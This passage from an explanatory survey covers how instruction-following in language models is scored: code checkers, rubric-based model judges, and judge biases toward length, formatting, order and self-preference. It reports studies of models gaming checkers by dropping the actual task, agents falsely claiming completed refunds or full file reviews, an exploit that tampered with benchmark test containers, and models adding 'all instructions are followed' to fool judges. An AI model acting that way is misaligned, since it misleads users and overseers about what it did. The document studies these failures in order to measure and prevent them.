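A checker gives an exact verdict only on what its code tests, and the code may not match the requirement. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* lists faulty cases from IFEval, including one in which a checker written for letters handled a requirement about the character "#". Another prompt tells the model to repeat a text that contains commas and also to use no commas. No answer can satisfy that prompt, so every model loses the same point, which lowers the scores without affecting the ranking.

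Other errors hurt some models more than others. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in Chinese and English for models that take images, found that the English checkers don't work for prompts translated into Chinese. The English word count relies on spaces, which written Chinese doesn't put between words, so a long Chinese answer could count as only a few words. The benchmark counts Chinese characters instead and has separate rules for splitting sentences in each language.

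Developers increasingly have a language model write the checkers. Annotators working on *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, reviewed such code and found that one checker for "Markdown format" passed an answer only if it had a heading, a list and emphasised text. They changed it to accept any one of these. A checker for JSON also contained a word count that belonged to a different requirement. Li, Sun and colleagues generated their checkers automatically and kept each one only if it ran and got more than 80% of six test cases right, so a checker could misjudge one of the six and still be kept. A language model also wrote the test cases.

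The best figures on how often rule-based checkers err come from mathematics, where the program compares a final answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. When these programs accept a maths answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Checking for a forbidden letter is simpler than checking that "1/2" equals "0.5", so IFEval's error rates may be much lower. Wrongly rejecting valid answers still matters for compliance, because it rewards a model for using the form the checker expects and so brings back some of the influence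 of formatting that code was supposed to remove.

A checker needs tests like any other program. In *Veritas*, a paper on a system that generates checkers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly demanding procedure for testing the official checkers of existing benchmarks. For each task they collect attempts with known correct verdicts, such as a reference solution, an attempt that does nothing, and a near miss, which for software repairs is the reference solution with one line missing. The checker has to accept the reference and reject some of the other attempts. Deleting any one of its checks should change the verdict on at least one attempt, because otherwise the collection can't show whether that check works. They settle surprising verdicts by hand and run everything three times. For a text requirement such as a word count, the equivalent attempts would include an answer of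 exactly 300 words, one of 299, a valid answer in an unusual layout, and "AAA".

### Full marks for ignoring the task

Even a checker without bugs may test very little of what the prompt asks for, as with the story in which code counted only the letter "i". Another IFEval prompt, which Zhou and colleagues use as an example, asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, in fewer than 487 words. The code checks only the word limit. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about a dozen words and passes, but an answer of the same length with the wrong name would also pass.

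In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers from recent models on IFBench, a newer benchmark that also scores by code. They collected two answers to each request, one with an added requirement and one without it. Code checked the requirement. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer dealt with the request from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Without the requirement, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The code gave this answer full credit, and the judges rated it 2.00.

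All the models compared did well on the requests alone. With the requirements added, quality fell most among the models that complied most often. Some drop is expected because an odd requirement can make any answer worse, and the judges may also have marked down strange formats. But a model can include five numbers and still explain something. The result suggests that some models score high on IFBench by giving up on the request to satisfy the checker. Developers may encourage this when they also use such checkers in training.

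*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* defends leaving content out of the score by arguing that a response must meet the requirements to follow the whole prompt. That is true, and it makes the code score an upper bound on full compliance, except where checkers wrongly reject valid answers. But upper bounds can't rank models, because a model that passes 90% of the checks may fully follow fewer prompts than one that passes 80%. The pattern that Yoon and colleagues found makes such reversals plausible.

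The remedy is to require a second check. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a training method, adds a step called IntentCheck, in which a language model works out what the instruction is really for and decides, yes or no, whether the answer achieves it. An answer earns the reward only if it passes this check as well as the checks on its requirements. The same rule works for evaluation:

pass = (meets every requirement) AND (does the task)

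The cost is that a fallible judge is back in the score. Suppose that a share t of answers does both things and a share g meets only the requirements. If the judge wrongly rejects a share m of the first group and wrongly accepts a share f of the second, and the code makes no mistakes, the measured pass rate is

t(1 − m) + g·f

With invented values of t = 0.60, g = 0.20, m = 0.05 and f = 0.25, code alone gives a score of 80% and the combined check gives 62%, against a true value of 60%. So even a mediocre judge can make the score much more accurate. Fluency can still mislead the judge, but only on answers that have passed the code check, so it can add at most g to the score. Yoon and colleagues also report the two checks separately, which shows whether a model loses points on the requirements or on the task.

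### Checking what an agent did

An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, changes files or a database and writes a message about what it did. The message is easier to get right, because a model can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore check each requirement against the state of the environment wherever that can settle it. They use the record of the agent's messages and actions only for things the state can't show, such as whether the agent asked a customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

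The tau-bench family of benchmarks, which simulates customer service, scores agents with code. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes one version, tau2-bench. A simulated customer asks for something like a flight change, the agent replies and uses its tools, and at the end a program compares the state of the environment with the task's specification. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if not. If an airline agent reports a refund of $686 and the database has no record of it, the agent gets 0.

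Advani used this to count false reports in 9,876 public runs by eight models; 1,730 of the runs failed. He searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and for phrases that admit failure. The search matched a human reading on 91.5% of 200 messages. In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent claimed to have completed the task. The rate was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. By domain, it was 47% in retail, 45% in airline tasks and 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Being checked might discourage false claims, but Advani notes that one domain with 15 cases isn't enough to establish this.

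These rates cover only failed runs. A user who sees a claim of success wants to know how often such claims are false, which these rates don't measure. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims, or 7%, would be false. If some successful runs ended without one, the share would be higher.

A cheaper alternative might be to have a model judge read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges and several prompts, measuring the probability that a judge ranks a false success as more suspicious than a real one (the AUROC). Random guessing would score 0.5, and no combination scored above 0.65, even with the task's specification in the prompt. The judges gave higher completion scores to transcripts that ended confidently, regardless of what had happened in the database. None of the five is among the strongest judges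 now available, but the experiment shows a bias that a state check avoids.

Measurements in other settings give a wide range:

- In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. Most of these claims came without a further look at the scene. A fresh judge that saw only the last images the agent had already received recognised most of the false claims as false.
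- *CodeActionBench* (2026), which also tests robot control and includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, found false claims of success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts for three configurations. Some attempts hit a time or tool limit before the agent could claim anything.
- *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement.

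In each of these settings, a score based on the agent's own report would have counted some failures as successes. The figures don't show which agents are more honest, because the tasks and the definitions of a claim differ.

### Work that leaves no trace, and weak state checks

Some instructions can be followed without changing the state. An agent told to review every file in a folder leaves the files as they were, whether or not it opened them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, check the log of tool calls instead. They ran 12 models on five review tasks, such as a security audit and a go/no-go decision on a software release, with 1,140 runs in total. All the files fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in any tool's output.

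Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended in an explicit claim of a full review and another 27.5% didn't disclose the gap. The combined rate of these two outcomes ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but they had told their users the review was incomplete.

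Code measured the coverage, but a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified what the agents claimed about it. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. The percentages therefore don't represent agents' work in general. The method is more widely useful because a tester can check any claim about an action against a log, without judging the quality of the result or guessing what the agent intended.

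State checks have a version of the "AAA" problem, because an agent that does nothing can pass. If the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, the correct final database may be the same as the initial one. Zhang and colleagues found weak checkers in 57 of 146 tau2-bench tasks, some of which accepted a near miss or a run where the agent did nothing. An agent can also reach the correct final state without following the required procedure. Advani cites an analysis of tau-bench by Cao and colleagues (2026) in which 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved violations such as skipping a required policy check. Testers can deal with the first problem by running an idle agent on every task, just as they would run a constant string on every prompt, but they need to check the log to catch the second.

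The agent must also be unable to tamper with the checker. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no tasks yet scored 100% on three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted the output as genuine. Copying the final files to a clean environment and running the tests there would prevent this.

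## Scoring compliance with a list of requirements and a model judge

Most requests contain requirements that no short program can check, such as a respectful tone or a fair summary. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke et al., 2024) found that rules could check only 17% of the requirements in 200 prompts from its benchmark, ComplexBench. A person or a model has to judge the rest, and people cost much more. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song et al., 2024) put the cost of grading 250 answers at $1,416 for three experts and $19.40 for GPT-4. Benchmarks therefore mostly use a model judge.

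If a judge gives an answer one overall grade, good writing can make up for a missed requirement. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared overall grading with grading each requirement separately on 100 answers. Three experts decided whether each answer met every requirement in its prompt, and their majority verdict served as the reference. When GPT-4 rated overall quality from 0 to 10 and any score above 5 counted as a pass, it agreed with the experts on 67% of the answers. When it gave a separate yes or no for each requirement, it agreed on 88%. The gap may overstate the benefit of separate grading, because 5 is a low bar for meeting every requirement and a stricter cut-off might have matched the experts more often.

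### From an instruction to a score

Someone lists every requirement that applies to the final answer, including any that carry over from earlier messages, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. The model judge then receives the prompt, the answer and the questions (one at a time or all together) and gives a verdict on each question. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give an example from a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the United States. The user wants five to eight hikes in a particular layout, with two of the earlier suggestions replaced. An expert wrote seven questions, and a human grader answered them for one response:

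| Requirement | What the grader found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | Eight | yes |
| Trail names in bold, italic, underlined headers | Bold only | no |
| One to three brief paragraphs per hike | Two each | yes |
| Shortest average time first | In order | yes |
| Time at the end of each section | All hikes include it | yes |
| Time written as "Xhrs Xmins" | Used throughout | yes |
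| The two earlier trails replaced | Replaced | yes |

Qin and colleagues instruct graders to answer "no" for even a minor deviation, and headers without italics or underlining clearly deviate from what the user specified. Many users would still be happy with this response.

The two usual scores are the share of requirements met and the share of instructions fully met. They are the same as IFEval's accuracy per requirement and accuracy per prompt, except that a model judge decides whether each requirement is met instead of a checking program. The hiking response meets 6 of its 7 requirements, so it counts as six passes and one failure in the first score and as a failure in the second. The two scores can rank models differently. On FollowBench, Qwen-Chat-14B met slightly more requirements than LLaMA2-Chat-13B (57.3% against 56.4%) but fully met fewer instructions (47.3% against 49.2%).

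InFoBench reports the share of requirements met, called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. The harder half of the instructions averages 6.29 requirements per instruction and the easier half 2.74, so the harder half determines 69% of the score. Claude 2.1 scored 86.4% and Llama-2-70b-chat 84.4%. If the two halves were weighted by their number of instructions instead, Llama would be slightly ahead, at about 85.9% against 85.4%, because it did better than Claude on the easier half.

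Lists also seem to help human graders agree with each other. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade answers from five models to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the list. The researchers converted both kinds of grade into pairwise rankings and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.284 for the overall scores and 0.532 for the lists. Part of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the answers, because the experts always used the list second.

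### How the main benchmarks build their lists

FollowBench starts with a simple request and adds one requirement per level, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. The model judge is given the whole series, which helps it identify what each level added. Without the series, its agreement with the experts fell from 88% to 79%.

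Besides the two shares at each level, Jiang and colleagues count how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first. GPT-4 averaged 3.3. This number is easy to understand but discards a lot of information, since a model that fails the first level and passes the other four scores zero. Passing a later level after failing an earlier one is common. When GPT-4 failed one level, it also failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time.

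At level five, GPT-4 met 72.3% of the requirements and fully met 61.9% of the instructions. If it had met each requirement independently, the second figure would be about 20%, so its failures must fall mostly on the same answers, perhaps because some of the tasks have only one right answer. The levels also provide a control run that takes little extra work, though the benchmark's own scores don't use it. The prompt one level down is identical except that it lacks the newest requirement, so checking the answer from that level against that requirement gives the default pass rate, which is how often the model meets the requirement without being asked.

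ComplexBench deals with requirements that depend on each other. One of its prompts asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*. A fluent English description could satisfy a question about its content, although the model chose the wrong branch of the instruction. Wen and colleagues therefore fail every requirement that depends on a failed one. If r_q is the verdict on question q (1 for yes, 0 for no) and D(q) is the set of questions that q depends on, the corrected verdict is

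r′_q = r_q × Π_{p in D(q)} r_p

The same rule applies when an instruction sets several tasks in sequence. On 500 pairs of answers, the rule raised the judge's agreement with human preferences from 0.574 to 0.614, while giving each answer an overall score from 1 to 10 produced agreement of 0.512. People could also declare a tie, so choosing randomly among the three options would match their preferences about a third of the time. Under this rule, though, a single mistaken "no" from the judge can make an answer fail several requirements.

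A model could also pick the right branch by luck. In the two-branch prompts that annotators wrote, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, so Wen and colleagues added versions with changed conditions to balance the positions. They then grouped versions that differed only in the condition, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting of a galloping horse, and gave credit only if the model met every requirement in every version. This is the matched-pair test described earlier. GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups whose instructions had conditions inside other conditions.

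AdvancedIF uses prompts and lists of requirements written by human experts for three kinds of instruction: complex single messages, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and system prompts, in which a developer sets rules for the whole conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether a response meets each requirement, and the response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single messages, 73.9% of the conversations and 72.8% of the system prompts.

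The low score on system prompts may be partly because their lists are longer, averaging 9.81 requirements, compared with 7.44 for single messages and 6.08 for conversations. If GPT-5's chance of meeting each requirement did not depend on whether it met the others, its pass rates would imply that it met each one about 98.1% of the time in single messages, 95.2% in conversations and 96.8% with system prompts. This assumption is crude, as the FollowBench results show, but the estimates suggest that conversations are the hardest per requirement. The absolute pass rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

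*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reduces the list to one question per conversation. The benchmark tests whether a model keeps to an instruction from the first message, uses details the user mentioned earlier, edits successive versions of a text reliably, and stays consistent with its own replies. A person writes each question so that a judge can answer it from the final reply alone. The example on Scale Labs' public page for the benchmark is whether any of the suggested dessert recipes contain nuts. The person who wrote the question has already worked out from the conversation why nuts matter, so the judge doesn't have to.

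Judges given these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for judges given only the raw conversation. The best model at launch passed 41.4% of the tests, so a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with the raters about 41% of the time for that model and less often for the others. The unguided judges did about as badly, which suggests that they mostly accepted plausible replies.

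But a single question can miss other failures, since a reply with no recipes at all would also pass a check for nuts. A model that ignored the instruction could also pass by chance, because many desserts contain no nuts. The benchmark makes this less likely by including only conversations that at least three of six leading models got wrong, so a typical answer from those models often failed. Scale Labs acknowledges that this selection biases the benchmark against those six models, and that requiring questions a judge can answer excludes some of the hardest conversations.

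| Benchmark | Size | Who writes the requirements | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 500 instructions | Subject experts | Requirements met |
| FollowBench | 820 instructions | People, often editing a model's drafts | Both shares, by level |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 instructions | Human annotators | Requirements met, after the dependency rule |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 conversations | Human experts | Conversations fully met |
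| MultiChallenge | 273 conversations | Human annotators | Questions passed |

### When the judge and the questions change

In March 2026, Scale changed the judge and the questions in MultiChallenge. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with human raters over 5 percentage points more often than the previous setup did. They also reviewed every task and revised about 54, or a fifth of the benchmark. Some had loosely worded questions, and others had several replies that could plausibly have counted as correct. When they re-ran the leading models, Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.67, followed by two versions of GPT-5 at about 63. The leaderboard has since added Meta's Muse Spark at 75.52.

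Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable. The rise from 41.4 at launch to 65.67 is probably mostly real progress, since even flipping a quarter of the revised tasks from fail to pass would add only about 5 points. But a difference of a few points between an old score and a new one could easily come from the revision. Adding a constant to the old scores wouldn't correct them, because higher agreement with people doesn't show whether the previous judge was too lenient or too strict, and its errors may have differed between models. A fair comparison requires rerunning the judge on the old answers with the revised questions.

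The same caution applies to scores from other laboratories. He et al. report that their training method raised Llama 4 Maverick's MultiChallenge score from 37.4 to 40.3, with o3-mini as the judge. Comparing these two scores is fair because the same judge graded both, but the 40.3 shouldn't be compared with scores on the official leaderboard.

### Code for what code can check

Model judges are often bad at counting, so evaluators commonly check verifiable requirements with code and leave the rest to a judge. Wen and colleagues measured the benefit on ComplexBench. For requirements that rules can check, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82.02% of the time, and adding rules raised this to 95.36%. The gain over all requirements was much smaller, from 85.56% to 87.82%, because rules apply to only 17% of them.

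Code may need to find the relevant part of an answer before it can check a requirement. One InFoBench instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, followed by a two-sentence summary. Counting the sentences in the whole answer doesn't show whether the summary has two. In ComplexBench, a language model first extracts the relevant passage, and a rule then checks it. This lets code check more requirements, but less reliably than when it runs on the whole answer, because the model can make extraction errors.

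In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the same division of labour for training. They used pairs of responses in which one follows the instruction better, taken from the IFBench dataset, which is unrelated to the benchmark discussed earlier. Code alone picked the better response 48.6% of the time, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, 37.4%, and the two together 58.1%. When the worse response broke only "soft" requirements on style or content, code scored 13.2% and the model 48.1%. Most of these scores are below the 50% expected from random choices, probably because a method got no credit when it gave both responses the same verdict.

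VerIF, their method, combines the verdicts as

F( Code(y, C_h), LLM(y, C_s) )

where y is the answer, C_h the "hard" requirements on length, format and keywords, and C_s the soft ones. Each part is 1 if the answer meets all the requirements of that kind and 0 otherwise. F can be the average or the product. Peng and colleagues trained with the average, which gives half marks to an answer that has the right length and keywords but ignores the requested style. That may be useful in training, where partial credit can guide a model. A measure of whether the answer followed the instruction should use the product, which gives that answer zero.

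### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

A judge can only apply the requirements that somebody wrote down. For InFoBench, one subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second checked them until both agreed. For AdvancedIF, the same person wrote the prompt and the list, which helps because the writer knows what they meant by the prompt. Other people then reviewed the list.

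Experts take too long to write lists for large training sets, so He and colleagues tuned Llama 4 Maverick to write them. Its lists had an F1 score of 0.79 when compared with expert lists for the same prompts. F1 combines the share of the model's items that the experts also had with the share of the experts' items that the model found. If the two shares were equal, the model would have missed about one in five of the experts' items, and about one in five of its own items would not have been on the experts' lists. If an item is missing, a response can fail that requirement without losing marks, and if an extra item is included, a compliant response can be marked down.

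Qin and colleagues deliberately leave out truthfulness, and He and colleagues avoid prompts that overlap with testing factual knowledge. None of the seven hiking questions is about whether the stated times are accurate, so a response with invented times, sorted and in the requested format, could get the same verdicts as an accurate one. Leaving out accuracy is reasonable for a benchmark meant to separate compliance from knowledge, but a high score then doesn't mean the user got a usable answer. ComplexBench includes questions on factual accuracy and on whether the answer completes the basic task regardless of the other requirements. The second kind helps prevent the IFEval problem in which an answer passes every check without doing the task.

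Even with a complete list, the score may not reflect how much each requirement matters. InFoBench has eight questions for its hotel-review instruction, and three of them concern the summary, so a response that leaves it out loses 3/8 of the score. Writing nine reviews that are otherwise fine might lose only 1/8 or 2/8. This difference comes from how finely the expert divided the request into questions, since the request doesn't give the summary more importance. *TOWER* (2024) tries to fix this by organising InFoBench's questions into a tree, which a model extracts from the instruction, and weighting them accordingly, but the weights are also a judgment that someone has to defend.

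Scoring by the share of instructions fully met requires no weights for individual requirements. Splitting a requirement into two questions doesn't change the result if the judge answers correctly, but more questions give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of met requirements, independently, a fully compliant answer passes a list of eight requirements about 85% of the time and a list of twenty about 67%. Real judges can be much worse. In Pan, Lin and colleagues' *RUBRICEVAL* (2026), GPT-4o did little better than chance on hard items.

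### Vague requirements

The wording of the questions also affects how much a judge can rely on its general impression. InFoBench's easier half includes a request for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the three questions used to score the response is whether the questionnaire is helpful for this. Qin and colleagues admit that people find it hard to agree on what "helpful" means, and they wrote the harder half partly to avoid such items. An item like "is engaging" also lacks a definite test, so a judge can easily answer "yes" because the text is fluent and well organised, and surface quality then counts as compliance.

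Unclear questions can also make scores unstable. Zhou and Shbita found that ComplexBench scores for identical outputs varied by up to 2% when the same judge ran with different random seeds. They attribute some of this variation to how the benchmark defines its questions. The top two models in Wen and colleagues' results, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were 1.2 percentage points apart.

A model can still mislead the judge when the questions are precise. A study by He and colleagues found that models in training learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers, which led the judge to pass them. The researchers added two items to every list, one on whether the answer is free of oddities such as long self-evaluations and one on whether its last sentence is complete. They say this fully solved the problem in their experiments, though the evidence they describe is qualitative.

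If the user never asked for an engaging text, the tester should drop the item or report it separately as a measure of quality. If the user did ask for one, deleting the item would leave part of the instruction untested. The tester could replace it with something more definite, such as whether the text opens with a concrete example, but the user didn't ask for that, and an engaging text might open differently. A better option is to test the vague item with a control run, in which the prompt doesn't ask for an engaging text. If the judge calls nearly as many of those answers engaging, the item adds little to a measure of compliance.

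## How model judges come to reward fluency, length and format

A grader has to go through the pond answer letter by letter to check whether it avoids the letter "e", but can tell from one quick reading that it is fluent. Most requirements are at least somewhat harder to check than surface quality, because the grader has to find the relevant part of the answer and compare it with the instruction, while surface quality is visible throughout the text. Models that write well also usually follow instructions well, so a model judge can agree with careful graders on ordinary answers while doing little checking, and then fail when a polished answer doesn't comply.

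### Why relying on the surface can pay off

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge sees pairs in which only one answer complies, and that the better-looking answer is the compliant one in 85% of them. The judge's own check picks the compliant answer 70% of the time, whichever answer looks better. When the check points to the worse-looking answer, the odds still favour the better-looking one by

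(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 2.4

So the judge does best by ignoring its own check and always choosing the better-looking answer, which makes it right 85% of the time instead of 70%. Developers who trained or selected judges for agreement on such pairs would favour this habit until the check became more than 85% accurate. The judge would then be wrong on every pair in which the worse-looking answer complies, which is 15% of them.

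A real judge probably gives some weight to both. If the example is roughly right, surface quality should matter most when requirements are hard to check or the answers are nearly equal, and least when one answer plainly fails. Several results below fit this, but none shows that the bias comes from a judge's training. Judges may also have learned from human preferences to value headings and lists in themselves, in which case better checking wouldn't remove the bias.

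The experiments show that irrelevant features, even a label, can change verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes tests in which labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. On LitBench, a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards the answer marked 2025, and a Gemini judge's by 4%.

### Length, formatting and order

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured preferences for length and formatting with pairs that have the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In other pairs, one version used markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The bias score for each feature is

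b = P(judge prefers the version with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other version)

which is 0 if the judge has no preference and 1 if it always picks the longer or formatted version.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the effect of order for 21 judges on MT-Bench. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position should pick the first answer half the time. Their score is the distance from one half. Five judges appear in both papers:

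| Judge | Longer version (Soumik) | Markdown version (Soumik) | Order (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.045 |

Formatting had the largest effect overall. To check whether markdown made the answers easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. Soumik's basic prompt asked for a general verdict, so a preference for markdown isn't necessarily a mistake about compliance. It would be a mistake if a tester used the same verdicts to measure instruction following, particularly when the instruction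 asks for plain prose.

The results for length are mixed. Three judges preferred padding, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version, though its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. When Soumik cut one answer short, all five judges chose the complete, longer version at least 88% of the time. They could evidently recognise a serious omission, so the preference for padding mainly affects pairs where neither answer has one.

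Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, including the three that preferred padding in Soumik's test. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. This measure is less direct than Soumik's, because MT-Bench answers of different lengths also differ in quality, and the two effects can cancel out. The values are also a little surprising, because chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with about 2,400 pairs. Soumik's controlled pairs are better evidence, but there are few of them, so it is too early to conclude that length bias has disappeared.

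Order bias has become small in some recent judges. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026. But it was 0.083 for GPT-5.4, released a month later, and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Soumik reports order bias of at most 0.04 for all five of his judges, even Gemini 2.5 Flash, but he tested them on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie.

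Swapping the order of two answers reveals whether a judge favours one position, and many evaluators count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Running the judge again in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with the same bias. Swapping can't correct for length or formatting bias, because each answer keeps its length and formatting in either position. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest order bias of the 21 judges but the largest formatting bias of Soumik's five.

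### When a judge grades its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. Counting how often a model picks its own answers doesn't measure this, because a strong model's answers may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval, a widely used set of user-style prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

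Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. Let ρ₀ be the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. The self-preference score is

β = ρ − ρ₀

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it usually preferred other models' answers to its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine did the opposite and three were close to zero. Better judges weren't consistently fairer. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when quality differed a lot, six had a score above 0.08, four had one below −0.08 and three fell in between.

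The measurement has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues treat as equality, although human experts' groupings agreed with the classification on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. Second, the baseline corrects for less than the paper claims. It includes every pair of other models' answers and designates each answer in turn, so by symmetry ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It therefore corrects for how often a judge reaches a consistent verdict, but not for which kinds of answer it prefers. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them would get a positive score even if it had no tendency to recognise or favour its own work.

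Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) offers an explanation of self-preference that would tie it directly to plausible text. On this account, a judge gives higher grades to text that it finds probable, as measured by a low perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ) )

where p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the judge assigns to the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. A model's own answers consist of tokens to which it gave high probabilities, so they would score well. If this is right, judges partly reward the very thing that a base model learns to produce, and they should favour other models' text just as much when it is equally probable.

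Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation in their main experiments, and their results are evidence against a simple version of it. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes them choose the most probable token at each step, so every model should have assigned high probability to its own answers. Yet nine of the twenty preferred other models' answers. Probability may still matter, but other preferences must sometimes outweigh it. A direct test would check whether a judge still prefers its own answers over others to which it assigns equal probability.

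Much of the apparent self-preference in earlier studies may have come from judges that couldn't identify the right answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for it. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. A judge that favours its own work should be less likely to vote for the replacement.

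On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B as a judge gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning, 0.3 points above the baseline, which is the chance it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points above its baseline. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. This fits the idea that judges vote for bad answers when they can't check them. It is weaker evidence about surface quality, because subtracting the baseline also removes any preference that another model's wrong answer triggers equally, such as a preference for confident, fluent prose.

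Newer judges still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked eight answers to each medical question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed it. The paper reports that neither answer quality nor explicit knowledge of who wrote the answer explains the gap. Medical opinions might explain it, since a model that favors a treatment would both recommend it and approve of answers that recommend it. That bias would still distort a ranking of models, but it wouldn't be a preference for style.

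### Why comparing two answers magnifies small differences

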